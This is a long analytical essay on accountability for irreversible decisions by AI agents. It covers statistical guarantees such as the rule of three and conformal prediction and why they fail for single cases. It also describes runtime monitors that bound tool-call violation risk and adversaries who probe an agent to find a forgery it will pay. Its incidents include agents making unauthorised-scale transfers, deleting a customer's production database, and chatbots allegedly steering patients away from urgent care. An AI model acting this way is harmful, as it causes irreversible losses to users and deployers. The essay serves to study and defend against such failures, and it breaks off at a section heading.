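# Accountability for single irreversible decisions by AI agents, and the limits of statistical guarantees

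## Two cases, and what accountability for one decision requires

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools, such as a payment interface or a hospital's booking system. Companies have begun to let agents pay invoices, and people ask AI systems whether a symptom needs a doctor tonight or can wait. Some of these decisions cause irreversible harm. A decision is accountable if someone can establish whether it complied with the rules and can assign responsibility for it. This is hard to achieve for a single decision because the assurances that come with agents are mostly error rates over many cases.

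*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program made up of a reasoning engine and a harness. The reasoning engine is usually a language model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that handles the user's messages, temporary storage and the tools. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details. For a transfer tool, the details might be an account number and an amount. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. The trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls in one run, with their inputs, their results and any approvals people gave.

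An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor anyone else can reliably undo its effect. A bank transfer counts as irreversible under this definition because the bank can sometimes recover the money if the recipient has not yet moved it, but customers cannot count on this.

### Two invented cases

A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent made no wrong payments in 3,000 test runs before launch. Then an invoice arrives that looks like a regular supplier's but names a new bank account. The agent sends $48,000 to that account, which belongs to a fraudster. By the time the company notices, the money is gone.

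A hospital uses a triage agent, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. For each patient, the agent produces a set of urgency levels that could be right, gives one piece of advice, and can book an appointment. The set contains the right level for 95% of patients. One patient describes her symptoms, the agent advises her to stay at home, and she dies.

The 95% figure is a distributional guarantee, which is a promise about the rate of correct or permitted behaviour over many cases, not about any one of them. The 3,000 clean test runs are evidence for the same kind of guarantee. What happened does not make either assurance false. Among 10,000 patients, the triage figure allows for 500 whose set lacks the right level, and the patient who died may be one of them. She may also be one of the other 9,500, because the guarantee covers whether the set contains the right level, not which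 level the agent advises. Her set may have contained both "emergency department" and "stay at home", and the agent gave her the second.

An individual guarantee holds for a particular case, given what anyone knows about it. Suppose the company's payment software blocks transfers to any account outside an approved list. If that block works, it holds for the $48,000 transfer as firmly as for any test run. The company would like a guarantee that the payment was right, but the block guarantees only that the account was on the list.

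### How far agents already pay and advise

The first case is close to current practice. In 2026 the card company Visa began a live pilot with two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, in which an agent pays business invoices. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, the buyer first approves an invoice. BILL's agent then identifies itself to the supplier's payment portal and pays by card, using a substitute code instead of the real card details and under controls tied to the approved instruction. Finance staff used to enter these payments by hand after approval. The agent now completes them without human authentication, according to Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*.

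Consumer products are moving the same way, though a person often takes the last step. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* lists Meta's Muse among several personal assistants that became able to buy on a cardholder's behalf in autumn 2026. In Singapore, the payment service AXS plans to open its network of more than 800 billing organisations to agents, according to The Straits Times' *AXS, Visa and Mastercard partner to let AI agents pay bills*. In Visa's demonstration, the customer confirmed the amount and card, then approved the payment with a face scan. Visa also says that its system blocks any amount other than the one the customer approved. That guarantee covers each individual payment, but it is narrow because it would not stop a customer from approving a forged bill. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that many shoppers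 remain wary of giving agents the final say.

In medicine, the public mostly uses AI for advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a consumer feature whose purposes include recommending how urgently a user should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that its errors may reach patients with no clinician in between. NewsX's *ChatGPT Advised Woman To Stop Taking Medication, She Died* cites OpenAI research which found that around 60% of American adults had used AI tools for health information in the previous three months. The figure comes from the company and covers much more than questions of urgency. Unlike these products, the hospital agent in the second case can also book appointments, but the harm in that case comes from its advice.

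### A documented transfer, and a disputed test of triage

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency by mistake. Its builder, Nik Pash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a Twitter account and a wallet containing $50,000, and had told it to be itself and have fun. A stranger created a crypto token in the agent's name and gave the agent five percent of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

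Then the session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent recovered the habit from them, but not the fact that it already owned a large stock of tokens. Someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance after the purchase instead of before. It found 52 million tokens, treated them all as the new purchase, and sent them all.

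There are two versions of what went wrong. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), attributes the transfer to a misread request for a small donation and values it at $441,000. In Pash's version, the agent understood the request well enough but miscounted its own holdings. His version deserves more weight because his post follows the failure step by step, while the OECD's summary is machine-written. But the story is also about his own oversight. The size of the loss is uncertain too, since the recipient reportedly got only around $40,000 for all the holdings, according to SolanaFloor's *ai agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings*, probably because he could not find enough buyers quickly.

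The best evidence on triage comes from a test with imaginary patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of 60 short patient descriptions written by clinicians, then compared the 960 answers with urgency levels that three physicians had assigned. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies (51.6%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. However, all 64 answers come from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

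*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency descriptions. The models gave too low an urgency in 17% of answers when the original format forced them to choose one letter from A to D. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the rewritten message but forced a letter. Every free-text error was advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow.

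They did not test ChatGPT Health, so the original measurement for that product still stands. But a rate that moves from 17% to 50% depending on the wording and answer format is a poor guide to what any one patient would be told. Newer models still sometimes understate urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison on respiratory questions, reports that this happened in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

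Real patients appear mainly in lawsuits. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, is suing OpenAI. The Daily Beast's *Pastor Sues ChatGPT After Medical Advice Nearly Killed Him* details his complaint. Winters says that ChatGPT encouraged him to rest in a recliner when he felt dizzy and to ignore friends and family who wanted him in hospital, and that it later dismissed a pain in his groin as minor. Shortly afterwards he was in intensive care with a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT is not a doctor. These are allegations, and they concern a chatbot that only gave advice, but they resemble the second invented case, in which a patient was advised to stay at home and then suffered grave harm.

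### Five questions about each decision

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, from the recoverability of actions to the integrity of the evidence. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

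They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. An audit in their sense can end without a yes or no. If a rule requires a person's approval but the record has no field for approvals, the verdict is "undecidable", however many other events the system logged.

This scheme covers what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. The company that lost $48,000 and the family of the dead patient will also ask whether the decision caused the harm and what redress is due. These five questions require different evidence, and answering one rarely settles another.

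What the agent did is easiest to establish in the payment case, because the decisive act was a tool call. A decent trace shows the account, the amount, the time and whatever the agent looked up beforehand. In the triage case, the decisive facts were a sentence the agent addressed to a patient and a booking it never made. A trace limited to tool calls may record neither, so the hospital also needs the conversation.

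A decision can break a rule only if a rule covered it. If the company required a person to approve any payment to a new bank account, the transfer broke that rule, and would have done so even if the account had been genuine. Without such a rule, the agent made a costly mistake but violated nothing. Lobstar Wilde's gift looks like a mistake of that sort, since Pash had told the agent to do whatever it wanted and mentions no cap on a single transfer. For triage, a rule such as "send every patient who reports crushing chest pain to the emergency department" can be checked against a record, but "give the right advice" is too vague. The 95% figure does not help here, because it measures only how often the set contains the right level, and a hospital could meet it while its agent broke a rule of this kind every day.

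Whether the agent's decision caused the harm is a separate question. The patient might have died in the emergency department too, or might have stayed at home whatever the agent advised. A clerk might have paid the same forged invoice. A long record does not remove this difficulty. In a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her off her seizure medication. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* mentions more than 270,000 messages between her and the chatbot, which the New York Times reviewed. But the medical finding was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and NewsX lists as an open question whether the chatbot can bear responsibility for such a death.

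Several parties could have to answer for the $48,000: the fraudster, the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the agent around it, the company that deployed it, and perhaps an employee who approved the invoice. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that agents can change where users start and route a task without changing where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. On that view, a hospital that buys its triage from an outside vendor may still have to defend the advice.

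Redress can fall far short of the loss even when the other answers are clear. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A customer who pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000 under such a cap, a quarter of the stolen sum. Redress can also come without a finding of responsibility. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive promised a refund, but the customer depended on his goodwill for it. When a patient has died, money goes to people other than the person harmed. Claimants may also want something besides money. Winters, who survived, is asking for damages and for stronger safety protections around medical advice from AI.

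## What a guarantee over many cases promises

The company's 3,000 clean test runs and the hospital's 95% figure each support a claim about a rate. The two claims come from different calculations, and a single harmful case can violate the assumptions of either calculation.

### Test runs without a failure

An agent that made no mistake in 3,000 runs may still make mistakes, only too rarely to show up in 3,000 runs. To see how high its error rate could be, suppose that the agent pays wrongly with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of n clean runs is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the p that solves

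(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent makes no wrong payments in n test runs, the highest error rate that would still give such a clean record at least a one-in-twenty chance is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the company's 3,000 runs, p is about 0.1%, so the tests are compatible with up to about 1,000 wrong payments in a million.

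This is only an upper limit, and the agent's actual failure rate may be far lower. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when an operator should let an agent act without approval, gives an upper bound of 25.9% for an agent with ten clean approvals. It also gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8.3%, that the eleventh run fails, assuming every failure rate was equally likely at the start. The same two calculations for 3,000 clean runs give 0.1% and 0.03%. So even a simple test record does not provide one agreed probability that the next payment will fail.

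Lowering the bound takes a lot of testing. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control policies learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The company would need about three million runs without a failure to bring its 95% confidence bound down to one wrong payment in a million.

Even a small error rate also makes at least one failure likely over enough actions. If the agent's true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrong payment in the next 3,000 would be 95%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that at a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions carry a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

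All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the payments the agent will make later. The same paper argues that neither assumption holds when the record consists of approvals. A reviewer who rejects bad payments keeps them out of the record, so a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer. The operator needs to know how often the agent would fail without review, and the record only gives the failure rate with review.

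Published zeros can be even harder to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. Readers cannot simply use these counts as n in the rule of three. If a developer reports 0% without a count or a rounding rule, the true number of events may not be zero. The paper selected one document per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

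*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the probability that a case will show a failure mode that testing has not yet revealed. To check the bound, the researchers simulated 1,000 test campaigns, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a pool of 4,961. Because they knew the whole pool, they could compare the bound with the true probability. The bound helps with rare failures that are already in the pool, but not with failures outside it, such as a fraudster's new trick.

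### How split conformal prediction works

The hospital's guarantee concerns sets of answers. Suppose the hospital used split conformal prediction, a standard way to turn any predictive model into one that outputs sets with a known error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the general algorithm. For triage with four urgency levels, it could run as follows.

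1. The hospital trains a model that gives each urgency level a probability.
2. It takes a fresh group of patients, say 999, whose right level physicians have established. For each of them it computes a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right level. A high score means that the model did badly on that patient.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and picks the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate it will accept and n is the number of calibration patients. With α = 0.05 and n = 999, this is the 950th score. Suppose that it is 0.88.
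4. For a new patient, it puts into the prediction set every level whose score would be 0.88 or less. In other words, the set contains every level to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12.

The model might give the patient who died a probability of 0.55 for "stay at home", 0.20 for "doctor this week", 0.15 for "emergency department" and 0.10 for "doctor today". Her set would contain the first three levels. The agent would advise her to stay at home, the most probable level, and her case would count as a success for the guarantee even if she needed the emergency department.

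The guarantee is marginal coverage, which means that the right answer lies in the set for a stated share of cases, averaged over all cases. If X is what the hospital knows about a new patient, Y is her right level and C(X) is her set, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999 others, her score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains her correct level.

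This argument does not depend on how good the model is. A useless model that gave each of the four levels a probability of 0.25 for every patient would produce sets containing all four, and the coverage guarantee would still hold. The hospital would learn of the problem from the size of the sets.

The 95% is also an average over possible draws of calibration patients, so an unlucky draw can leave the hospital with a system whose true coverage is lower. With 999 calibration patients, true coverage would usually fall between about 93.6% and 96.3%. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an organisation sets one limit on the error rate among answers the AI system releases without a person, and a separate limit on the chance that calibration will select a rule that breaks the first. This is closer to what the hospital needs because it concerns the answers people actually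 receive, but it is still a rate across many released answers, and the patient received only one.

### Average coverage can hide a badly served group

Suppose that 9,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have common complaints, and that their sets contain the right level 99% of the time. The other 1,000 have unusual complaints, and their sets contain it only 59% of the time. The system misses the right level for 90 patients with common complaints and 410 with unusual ones, a total of 500 in 10,000, so the average is 95% and the hospital's claim is true. But a patient with an unusual complaint has a 41% chance that her set doesn't contain the right level.

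Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are accurate enough for older patients. They argue that this kind of average guarantee, called marginal coverage, is not enough in practice, since a patient takes no comfort from a very accurate prediction for somebody else.

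What such a patient would want is conditional coverage, which requires the same share for every kind of case separately, down to the single set of characteristics:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Here x is one complete description of a patient, such as her age, temperature and symptoms. The system would have to reach 95% among patients with exactly that description.

Even conditional coverage would be a rate, because the system could still miss the right level for one in twenty patients whose records match hers in every detail. The rate would also depend on what the hospital chose to record about her, which is a form of the reference class problem. Still, conditional coverage is the closest this kind of statistics comes to a guarantee about one person.

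### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Conditional coverage is easy to get if patients fall into only a few groups. A hospital that recorded only whether a patient was over 65 could calibrate the two groups separately, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works. But each group needs enough calibration patients. For 95% coverage, the formula in step 3 requires at least 19. With fewer, it gives a position past the end of the list of scores, and the set must then include every level. Once the record contains an exact temperature, a pulse and a description in the patient's own words, hardly any two patients share all their characteristics.

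Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved a limit on conditional coverage, which is a guarantee that holds for each exact description of a case rather than on average across cases. Their result applies when characteristics vary continuously, so that no exact description has a positive probability of recurring. As Barber and colleagues restate it, a method that guarantees conditional coverage whatever the population looks like must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point. A doctor using such a method could not give a patient a useful range for a numerical outcome such as a change in blood pressure.

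There are only a few urgency levels, so the penalty takes a different form. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that with finitely many possible answers, the expected size of the set is at least (1 − α) times the number of answers. With four levels and 95% coverage, the set must contain at least 3.8 levels on average. The hospital could do equally well by ignoring the patient and naming all four levels 95% of the time and none the other 5%.

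The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows why. For any description x and any urgency level y, even an absurd one, there could be a second population almost identical to the real one, except that a tiny share ε of patients all have exactly description x and need level y. The method must work in every population, so in this one it must include y in the set for x at least 95% of the time. But a sample of n patients has at most an nε chance of containing any of the added patients, and without them it looks just like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore include y in the real population too, with a probability of at least 95% − nε. Since ε can be as small as one likes, that probability must be at least 95%. The same is true for every y, so each level must be in the set at least 95% of the time.

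Tibshirani and colleagues reach the same result through the theory of hypothesis tests. They treat a prediction set as the list of answers that a test does not reject. The set has good coverage if the test seldom rejects the right answer, and it is small if the test often rejects wrong ones. They show that a test with conditional coverage has no useful power, because it rejects at most 5% of the time, averaged over the possible answers. They also show that any method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable data (roughly, data whose order carries no information) must be a form of conformal prediction. The hospital would therefore have the same problem with any other equally general method.

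The result applies to guarantees made without assumptions, and adding assumptions allows stronger ones. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of ordinary linear regression. If the outcome really is a linear function of the characteristics plus normally distributed noise of constant size, the textbook prediction interval has exact conditional coverage. Other methods assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, and they approach conditional coverage as the data grow without limit. That assumption is often reasonable in medicine, but it is least safe when one small detail separates a harmless headache from a dangerous one, which is also when a triage error does the most harm.

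The theorem also implies that a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every population must give uninformative sets in every population with continuous characteristics. It can't give small sets for the well-behaved ones and huge sets only for the strange ones.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a certain share of patients, say 10%, rather than for every single description. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 99.5%. The system then misses the right level for only 50 patients in 10,000. Even if all 50 belong to one group of 1,000, that group still has 95% coverage. But the sets become much larger, because the hospital has to include levels that are very unlikely according to the model.

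The main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than the crude one of raising overall coverage, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing medically in common. The weaker requirement also guarantees nothing for groups that make up less than 10% of patients. Lowering that threshold to 1% would raise the necessary overall coverage to 99.95%.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

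In practice, the hospital can choose the patient groups that matter instead of seeking a guarantee for every group. It can fix these groups before calibration and compute a separate threshold for each. It can also group patients by the right answer, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call label-conditional coverage. This may be more important for triage. If 4% of patients are emergencies, a system could leave "emergency department" out of every emergency patient's set and still reach 95% coverage overall. Label-conditional coverage would require 95% of emergency patients' sets to include it, which takes enough emergencies among the calibration patients.

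Fixed groups of this sort cannot overlap, but a patient can be over 65, diabetic and short of breath all at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed that restriction. Their method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the groups to which a patient belongs. If the hospital names K groups, then for each group G

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X in G) ≤ 1 − α + K / ((n + 1) × P(X in G))

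The lower limit is the guarantee. The upper limit shows how far coverage can exceed the target, and excess coverage usually means sets that are larger than necessary. With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration patients, a group that makes up 5% of patients has coverage between 95% and 99%. For a group that makes up 0.5%, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it no longer rules out sets that contain every level. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly the target coverage.

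The same mathematics covers some changes in the mix of patients. Conditional coverage is equivalent to correct average coverage under any reweighting of the patients, such as counting the elderly twice. Gibbs and colleagues guarantee the correct average for a chosen family of reweightings. They cannot give an exact guarantee for much richer families, where none is possible, so they estimate the coverage users will get.

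This is an improvement on a single average. If the hospital had chosen the group beforehand, it could tell the family that its sets contained the right level for 95% of women over 60 with chest pain. But a system with 95% coverage both among women over 60 and among patients with chest pain can still have low coverage for women over 60 with chest pain, unless the hospital specified that combination too. Nobody can specify every combination, and the impossibility theorem applies again as the groups become finer.

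A hospital can at least look for groups it failed to name. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn this search into a prediction problem. They take patients whose right level is known, note whether each patient's set contained it, and train a second model to predict from a patient's characteristics whether the set did. If conditional coverage holds, no model can beat the constant prediction of 95%. If the second model beats that constant on patients outside its training data, some patients are getting worse coverage than others.

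One version of their measure estimates the gap between coverage and the target, averaged over patients. In the triage example, coverage is 4 percentage points too high for nine tenths of patients and 36 points too low for the rest, so the average gap is 7.2 points. With a weak second model, the estimate would be lower. The measure is only a lower bound, so a low value does not show that the true gap is small. Among older diagnostics, comparing coverage across clusters of patients takes a lot of data in each cluster, and searching for the worst slice of the data tends to exaggerate the problem when test cases are few.

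### Bounding the probability that an agent breaks a rule

Prediction sets concern answers, but the payment agent acts through tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute a bound for the actions of a single run. A monitor intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and checks it against a policy written as logical rules, such as "no file with sensitive data may go to an outside recipient". But the facts needed for this check are often uncertain. For example, a classifier may give only a probability that a file is sensitive.

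A simple monitor turns each probability into a yes or no. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe two messages, one with a 45% chance of revealing a company's secrets and the other with a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless and lets the agent send them on. Yet the chance that at least one reveals a secret is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

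Their alternative keeps the probabilities and asks how bad the combination could be. The monitor knows how likely each fact is but not how the facts are correlated. It therefore considers every joint distribution μ that fits the known probabilities and takes the one with the highest probability of a violation:

R* = max over μ of P_μ(violation)

This is distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing or judging an action by the worst distribution consistent with what one knows. In the paper's worked example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The agent leaks sensitive information if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

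If the three facts are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction tool fails only when A is sensitive, which raises the first route's probability to 0.1. The tool also never fails when B is sensitive, so the probabilities of the two routes add up to 0.3. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the transfer under the worst-case calculation but allow it if it assumed independence.

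The difference can be much larger. Suppose the company in the payment case runs two checks for forged invoices, one that misses 2% of forgeries and another that misses 1%. If the misses are independent, only 0.02% of forgeries get past both. In the worst case, the weaker check misses every forgery that the better one misses, so 1% get past both, fifty times as many. This is plausible, since both checks may rely on the same logo and supplier name.

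The exact calculation becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, so the monitor uses an approximation that tracks single facts and pairs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that this approximation never falls below the exact worst case. They tested it on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, with risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every run that the exact bound would have blocked, and those runs made up at least 98% of its blocks. On one of the benchmarks, a simulation that assumed independence missed between 30% and 40% of the runs it should have blocked. But the researchers generated the probabilities for these runs at random and left out the more complex runs. The experiment shows that the approximation is accurate, but not how often real agents leak data.

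Of all these guarantees, this one comes closest to the single decision because it uses the history of the run in question. But it still depends on rates, such as how often the redaction tool fails, which an engineer estimates by testing the tool on many examples and taking an upper bound, as the company did with its 3,000 runs. On long runs the bound can also drift towards 100% even when each risk is small, because the worst case has to allow for more and more unfavourable combinations. And a bound of 5% calculated before an action can't be used to determine afterwards whether that action broke the rule.

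### When someone else chooses the case

Conformal prediction and the rule of three both require the new case to resemble the earlier ones. For conformal prediction, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them, old and new together, is equally probable. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. This no longer holds if an adversary picks the case, because he can choose one from the far end of the ranking.

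In the payment case, suppose that 30 of the company's 3,000 test invoices were forgeries and the agent handled all 30 correctly. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 10% on its error rate for forgeries, a hundred times the overall bound of 0.1%. If the tests included no forgeries, they give no bound for forgeries. The overall bound doesn't apply to the fraudster's invoices, because he sends only forgeries.

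A fraudster can choose which forgery to send. If the agent would pay only one forged design in a thousand, a fraudster who can test designs on a copy of the agent will look for that one and send it. The error rate on a random forgery is still 0.1%, but the chance that the company's agent pays the next forgery it receives is close to 100%.

Methods that allow for a changing mix of cases do not solve this. The guarantee by Gibbs and colleagues covers some such changes, but it assumes that cases with the same characteristics still have the same right answers. The forged invoice breaks that assumption because it should not be paid, even though it looks like the invoices from a regular supplier that it had always been right to pay.

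Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for an attacker who can feed the agent malicious instructions and knows the policy, but they assume the attacker cannot affect how often the tools fail. They suggest that this can hold if the tools receive only trusted inputs or are robust to the changes an attacker could make, but they do not test it. The assumption is hard to defend for a tool that checks invoices for forgery, because the forger writes the document the tool examines.

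New patients can differ from those used for calibration, even though triage usually has no adversary. A hospital might calibrate its agent on notes written by clinicians and then open it to people who type their symptoms into a phone. A guarantee based on the notes would not carry over to the typed messages, since error rates can change sharply with wording and answer format, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found.

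The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes methods for cases that an adversary chooses. A common one adjusts the threshold after every outcome, making the sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. The share of misses then approaches the target in the long run, whatever the adversary does. But the method adjusts for an error only after someone has noticed it, and in the payment case the first such error costs $48,000.

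## Why one case has no agreed probability of error

The patient's family might reply that averages are irrelevant and ask the hospital for the risk in her case alone. The company might ask how likely this particular $48,000 payment was to be wrong. The hospital can calculate several different answers from its records, but it can't tell from them which one applies to her.

### One patient, several error rates

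Suppose the patient who died was 67, had an unusual complaint and wrote to the agent at night. The set of urgency levels left out the correct one for 5% of all patients, 41% of those with unusual complaints, 8% of those over 65 and 3% of those who wrote at night. All four rates are correct, and she belonged to all four groups.

A reference class is the group of similar cases whose error rate someone uses to estimate the probability of error in one case. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many such groups, and their rates differ.

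Combining her characteristics can leave too few earlier patients to estimate the error rate precisely. Perhaps only 12 were over 65, had an unusual complaint and wrote at night. If the set lacked the right level for three of them, the rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. If the group must also match her pulse and medication, she is its only member. Guarantees of conditional coverage fail for much the same reason.

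The payment has the same problem. The company's upper bound of 0.1% covers payments in general. If only 60 of its 3,000 test runs involved a new bank account, the bound for payments to new accounts is about 5%. The bound for forged invoices was about 10%, but the company could not have used it before paying, because it did not yet know the invoice was forged. So the choice of class also depends on whether one estimates the probability of error before or after the payment.

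### Individualised risk and individual risk

In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can pick a few characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking, and look up the death rate among people who share them with Sam. Dawid calls this an individualised risk. It is useful, but it describes a group, and people often confuse it with Sam's individual risk.

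An individual risk would be a fact about Sam. The group's rate could be used as his risk only if the chosen characteristics included everything relevant about him or, if probability is taken as personal belief, if the insurer knew nothing else that set him apart. Dawid considers neither condition fully realistic. He gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from a testing company's statement that carriers of certain mutations have risks of "up to 87%".

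Dawid sees no reason why the rate should stabilize as the insurer adds more details about Sam, and little evidence that it does, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. With enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might even become 0 or 1.

Dawid also tries the reverse route, which starts from forecasts for individuals and tests them against outcomes. Calibration requires the average forecast to match the share of cases in which the event occurs. In its strongest form, this must hold in every subset that can be picked out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. But either could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the test cannot settle the forecast for any one person. Dawid concludes that objective individual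 risks do not exist, which would mean that a hospital unable to state the patient's true risk has not overlooked anything.

### Equally good models disagree about the same person

*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) collects medical studies that applied several risk models to the same patients. In the clearest one, Lemeshow and colleagues (1995) used two models to predict deaths among 11,320 intensive care patients. The models were similarly accurate, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. Yet their predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients, and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors but shared only three, so they placed the same patient in different reference classes.

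A small example in Stern's paper shows that accuracy cannot determine one patient's risk, because equally accurate models can disagree about it. Suppose three of six patients will die, and a model sorts the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom die, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom dies. Nine different groupings fit this description, all equally accurate, and each patient is high-risk in some and low-risk in others. Lemeshow and colleagues accepted such models for judging how well intensive care units perform, but not for deciding one patient's care.

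Models that are equally accurate and use exactly the same information can also give one person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models to classify medical images, in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. With two exceptions, statistical tests could not distinguish the accuracy of the models within a batch. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one batch for blood cells to 50% in one for breast ultrasound.

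The 50% figure includes even cases where only one model out of 50 dissented. Disagreement also fell when Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger, more accurate model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that disagreement can be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many equally good models exist.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that disagreement between models may mark a case as fundamentally difficult, and Lockfisch and colleagues propose sending such cases to human experts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because on some images all 50 models gave the same wrong answer.

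### How two models can correct each other

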